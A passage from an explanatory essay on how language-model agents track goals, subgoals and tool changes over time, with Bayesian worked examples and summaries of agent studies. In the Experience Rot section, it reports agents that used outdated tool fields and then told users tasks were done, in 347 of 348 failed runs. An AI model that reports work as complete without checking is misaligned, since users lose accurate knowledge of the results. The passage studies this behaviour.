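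A switching filter doesn't correct the error that arises when an agent counts its own choices as evidence. Suppose the best option changes with a hazard rate of 0.01, and the agent assigns a belief of 0.99 to an option that has just stopped being the best. With the correct update, four failures in a row lower the belief to 0.33. If the agent counts its own choices as evidence, the belief stays at 0.99 however often the option fails.

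The error matters less when outcomes are informative. If a wrong option were ten times as likely to fail as the best one, a single failure would outweigh the factor of 6. For this reason, Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in many practical domains.

An agent that treats its own actions as evidence about its goal could also drift away from that goal. For example, an agent that has to add a feature might spend 50 steps tidying up tests on the way. If each step is 1.1 times as probable when tidying the tests is the whole goal, counting the steps as evidence shifts the odds toward that goal by a factor of $1.1^{50}$, or about 117. The agent's belief in its real goal then drops from 0.99 to 0.46. If it treats the steps as its own choices instead, the belief stays at 0.99.

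Language models can make this error because ordinary training treats every token alike, whoever wrote it. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training and scoring it against what an informed expert would have done at that point. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on the consequences of its own actions. In an example from *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), a distance calculator returns an error message that it now requires mode 3. A model trained with reinforcement learning changed its next call from mode 2 to mode 3, while one trained on demonstrations ignored the message. This fits the theory, but it is only one example, and the two models may differ in other ways.

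### Switches that the agent decides on

An agent's own words are sound evidence of a switch when they cause it. Ortega and colleagues note that if the choice of a box came first and determined where the prize was, the choice would show where the prize was. Subgoals work the same way. When an agent writes "I have found the function, now I'll edit it", the sentence makes editing the current subgoal, so the switching filter can treat it as a fully reliable marker of the switch.

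An agent can reliably follow a new subgoal only if it writes the subgoal down. A language model chooses each action from its context, so if the new subgoal isn't there, the model has to infer it from its own latest actions. It is then not much better off than the people in the study by Baker and colleagues, who guessed a moving dot's goal from its path. A written plan or a tool call that opens a sub-task avoids this by putting the subgoal in the context.

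The sentence also shows only that the agent has moved on. The agent's claim that it finished the old subgoal is not evidence that it did, because that depends on the state of the environment.

### One coding episode

A user asks an agent to add a date filter to a program's export command. While the agent is working, an automatic update makes the test runner treat warnings as failures, and nobody tells the agent.

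| Step | What happens | Goal | Subgoal | Test runner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent starts reading the code | Add the filter | Find the export code | Ignores warnings |
| 7 | The agent writes that it will now build the filter | Same | Build the filter | Same |
| 12 | The update arrives | Same | Same | Counts warnings as failures |
| 15 | The agent decides to run the tests, and they fail | Same | Test the filter | Same |
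| 16 | It runs the tests on the old code, and they fail too | Same | Same | Same |

The goal never changes, so the request remains good evidence of it throughout. The agent chooses to change its subgoal at steps 7 and 15. The test runner changes at step 12, and the agent can learn this only by running tests.

Different parts of the context become outdated at different times. The search commands from the first six steps are a poor guide to what the agent should do at step 8, but the export code is still where those searches found it. The agent's knowledge of the test runner becomes outdated at step 12, in the middle of a subgoal.

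At step 15, the agent has to decide what caused the test failure. Suppose its edits are wrong 20% of the time and there is a 1% chance that the test runner has changed. The tests fail with probability 0.9 if either or both of these are true, and with probability 0.02 otherwise. After the failure, the probability of a wrong edit is 0.89 and that of a changed test runner is only 0.04, so it is reasonable for the agent to suspect its own code first.

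Rewriting the filter, however, is a slow way to find out whether the test runner has changed. Even if each new version is independently right 80% of the time, the probability of a changed test runner rises only to 0.18 after one failed rewrite and 0.49 after two. Running the tests on the old code, which passed before, is far more informative. If they fail as well, the probability rises from 0.04 to 0.68. If they pass, it drops below 0.01. An agent that can act, unlike one that only predicts, can choose the observation that best distinguishes between its explanations.

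### Agents that repeat an outdated call

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, tested whether agents check their tools in this way. They built a small calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. An agent first completed a task successfully on one version. In the same conversation, it then got a similar task, either on the same version or, without being told, on the other. A third group of agents did only the second task.

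In one case, the calendar tool's field for participants changed from "attendees" to "guests". The tool definition in the agent's context already listed the new name, but the agent kept using "attendees". The calendar accepted the call, ignored the unknown field and stored an event without participants. The agent told the user the event was scheduled.

The table shows how often six models succeeded at the final task. In the first row, the documentation gave a value's range, for example 1 to 4 for priority, but not which end is highest.

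| Documentation | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of the value only | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

The agents in the first row may have reasoned well despite their low success, because nothing they could read before acting revealed the change. If such changes are rare, the old meaning is the best guess. The agents could have read the stored result afterwards, and this remedy worked, but it more than doubled the number of model calls. The second row is stronger evidence of an error, because no plausible hazard rate justifies trusting an old call over the current tool definition. Even when that definition listed the current fields or values, agents with outdated experience succeeded only 49% of the time.

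The agents mostly failed because they didn't look up the fields. When only the documentation listed them, agents without experience always searched it before their first write. At most 6% of agents with experience did so, regardless of whether that experience was valid. An agent that skips the lookup never sees the evidence that could correct its assumptions. If a lookup takes 5 seconds and an undetected failure wastes 20 minutes of the user's time, checking is worthwhile once the probability of a change exceeds about 0.4%.

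Xu and colleagues found that the failure got worse with more earlier tasks. This result alone doesn't show an error, because a Bayesian agent that learns the hazard rate would also trust a tool more after a long stable stretch. The results with histories the researchers wrote themselves are more informative. When such a history included a single step in which the agent checked the tool, most of the loss disappeared, because agents copied the check along with the call. The agents seem to have imitated the record of their own behaviour whether or not it still applied, much like those in the five-option simulation.

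When agents had complete documentation, 347 of 348 failed runs ended with the agent reporting that the task was done. An agent's statement that it has completed a subgoal is therefore weak evidence that it has. Announcing the update barely helped, so these agents also failed to make full use of an explicit signal of the change.

Most of the six models are small and fast, and stronger models may check more often. The services also accepted every outdated call without returning an error, which is a hard but plausible case.

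### Agents in an unfamiliar environment

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) changed the environment but kept the goal in *When Successful Strategies Fail*. They started with tasks that an agent solves by typing commands. They then looked for an assumption that a successful solution relied on, such as a folder being writable, and changed the environment to make that assumption false. The agent had to discover this and find another solution. The next table shows the results on 87 pairs of tasks based on the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark.

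| Model | Original tasks solved | Changed tasks solved | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8% | 79.7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75.9% | 46.6% | 39% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 73.8% | 61.4% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.0% | 54.0% | 18% |
| Grok-4.20 | 40.0% | 16.6% | 59% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.0% | 13.3% | 53% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 21.1% | 6.9% | 67% |

Singh and colleagues measure adaptation by the gap in percentage points, which is similar for GPT-OSS-120B (15 points) and Kimi-2.6 (12 points). But GPT-OSS-120B had few successes to begin with and lost half of them, while Kimi-2.6 lost a sixth. GPT-5.5's result may overstate how well it adapts, because GPT-5.5 also designed the changes and the researchers kept only tasks that it had solved at least once.

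Some changed tasks may be harder because they need extra work. To separate this from a failure to notice the change, the researchers told agents in advance what was different, which recovered a substantial part of the lost performance. Agents that weren't told had often seen evidence of the change, but the weaker ones repeated the failed approach or gave up early. In the coding episode, such an agent would keep rewriting the filter without ever running the tests on the old code.

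The environment in these tests differed from a usual one from the first step onward, so the agents had no outdated evidence in their context. Their training had taught them how computers usually behave, and this misled them. In Bayesian terms, these experiments test the prior over environments, not the hazard rate.

Agents can fail to replan even when they are told about a change. In *Hell or High Water* (2025), agents received explicit messages that a function was unavailable and that they should try another. They still didn't reliably find a backup plan, although the larger open models did far better than the small ones. The models tested are now old, but the result is a good reason for tests to score detection and replanning separately.

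### Measuring recovery

None of these studies measured how an agent recovers over a series of tasks after a change. In their survey of agents that learn from rewards in their context, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Run and Ding (2026) argue that recovery should be a standard measure. They define recovery time as the number of steps until the agent's average performance over a short window reaches a chosen share of what a fully informed agent achieves. They also point out that an agent's average reward over a whole run can hide a complete failure after the change.

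Their proposed test runs the same situation with four contexts: an empty one, one with only current evidence, one with current and outdated evidence, and one cut off exactly at the change. The drop in performance when outdated evidence is added to current evidence shows how much it misleads the agent. *Experience Rot* makes nearly the same comparison. When the tool definition supplied the current fields or values, adding an outdated call lowered success by at least 39 points.

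Run and Ding trace much of the problem to training. Algorithm distillation, for example, trains a network on another algorithm's complete learning histories so that the network learns to improve with experience. If the tasks in those histories never change, the network also learns to keep relying on whatever once earned a high reward. Methods that retrieve old episodes from a memory have a similar weakness, because the most similar or most successful episode may come from before the change. Other methods estimate the value or effect of each action from the context instead of imitating past behaviour, but they too depend on which episodes the context contains. The survey recommends including training contexts in which old and new evidence conflict. It also recommends testing both an old task that returns and one that never does, because otherwise an agent that quickly forgets everything could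 appear adaptable.

### Whether one level of tasks is enough

A change-point model with independent segments can't describe the coding episode because it would discard the request and the location of the export code at every switch. Lowering the hazard rate preserves the request but also the outdated knowledge of the test runner.

A single-level hidden Markov model could describe the episode if each hidden state were a combination of goal, subgoal and tool behaviour. With ten goals, three subgoals per goal and two ways for the test runner to behave, there are 60 combinations and 3,540 switching probabilities to learn. If the goal, the subgoals within each goal and the test runner each have their own transition rule, there are 152 switching probabilities. Separate rules also let the agent apply what it learns about the test runner to other goals. An agent that discovers the update while building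 a date filter should expect the same behaviour from the test runner when it fixes an unrelated bug the next day.

Nesting subgoals under the goals they depend on covers only part of this. The test runner's behaviour isn't part of any goal and can persist after all of them have ended, so it needs to be represented separately from the goal, not nested under it.

*Experience Rot* offers some evidence that agents already separate the details of a request from their knowledge of the tool. The final task was a new request with its own title, date and participants, and agents replaced those details while keeping what they knew about the tool. When that knowledge was still valid, it raised success from 63% to 100%. There would have been no gain if agents discarded everything at each new request. However, the agents lacked a sensible hazard rate for the tool, since they trusted it almost completely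 after one success.

The evidence for nested subgoals is weaker. None of these agent studies varied the subgoal while holding the goal and the environment fixed. Researchers could do this by interrupting agents partway through subgoals of different lengths and recording what they do next. An agent that keeps track of both the goal and the subgoal should return to the original goal equally well after 5 steps and after 50, while one that treats its own recent actions as evidence about the goal should drift further from it the longer the subgoal lasted.
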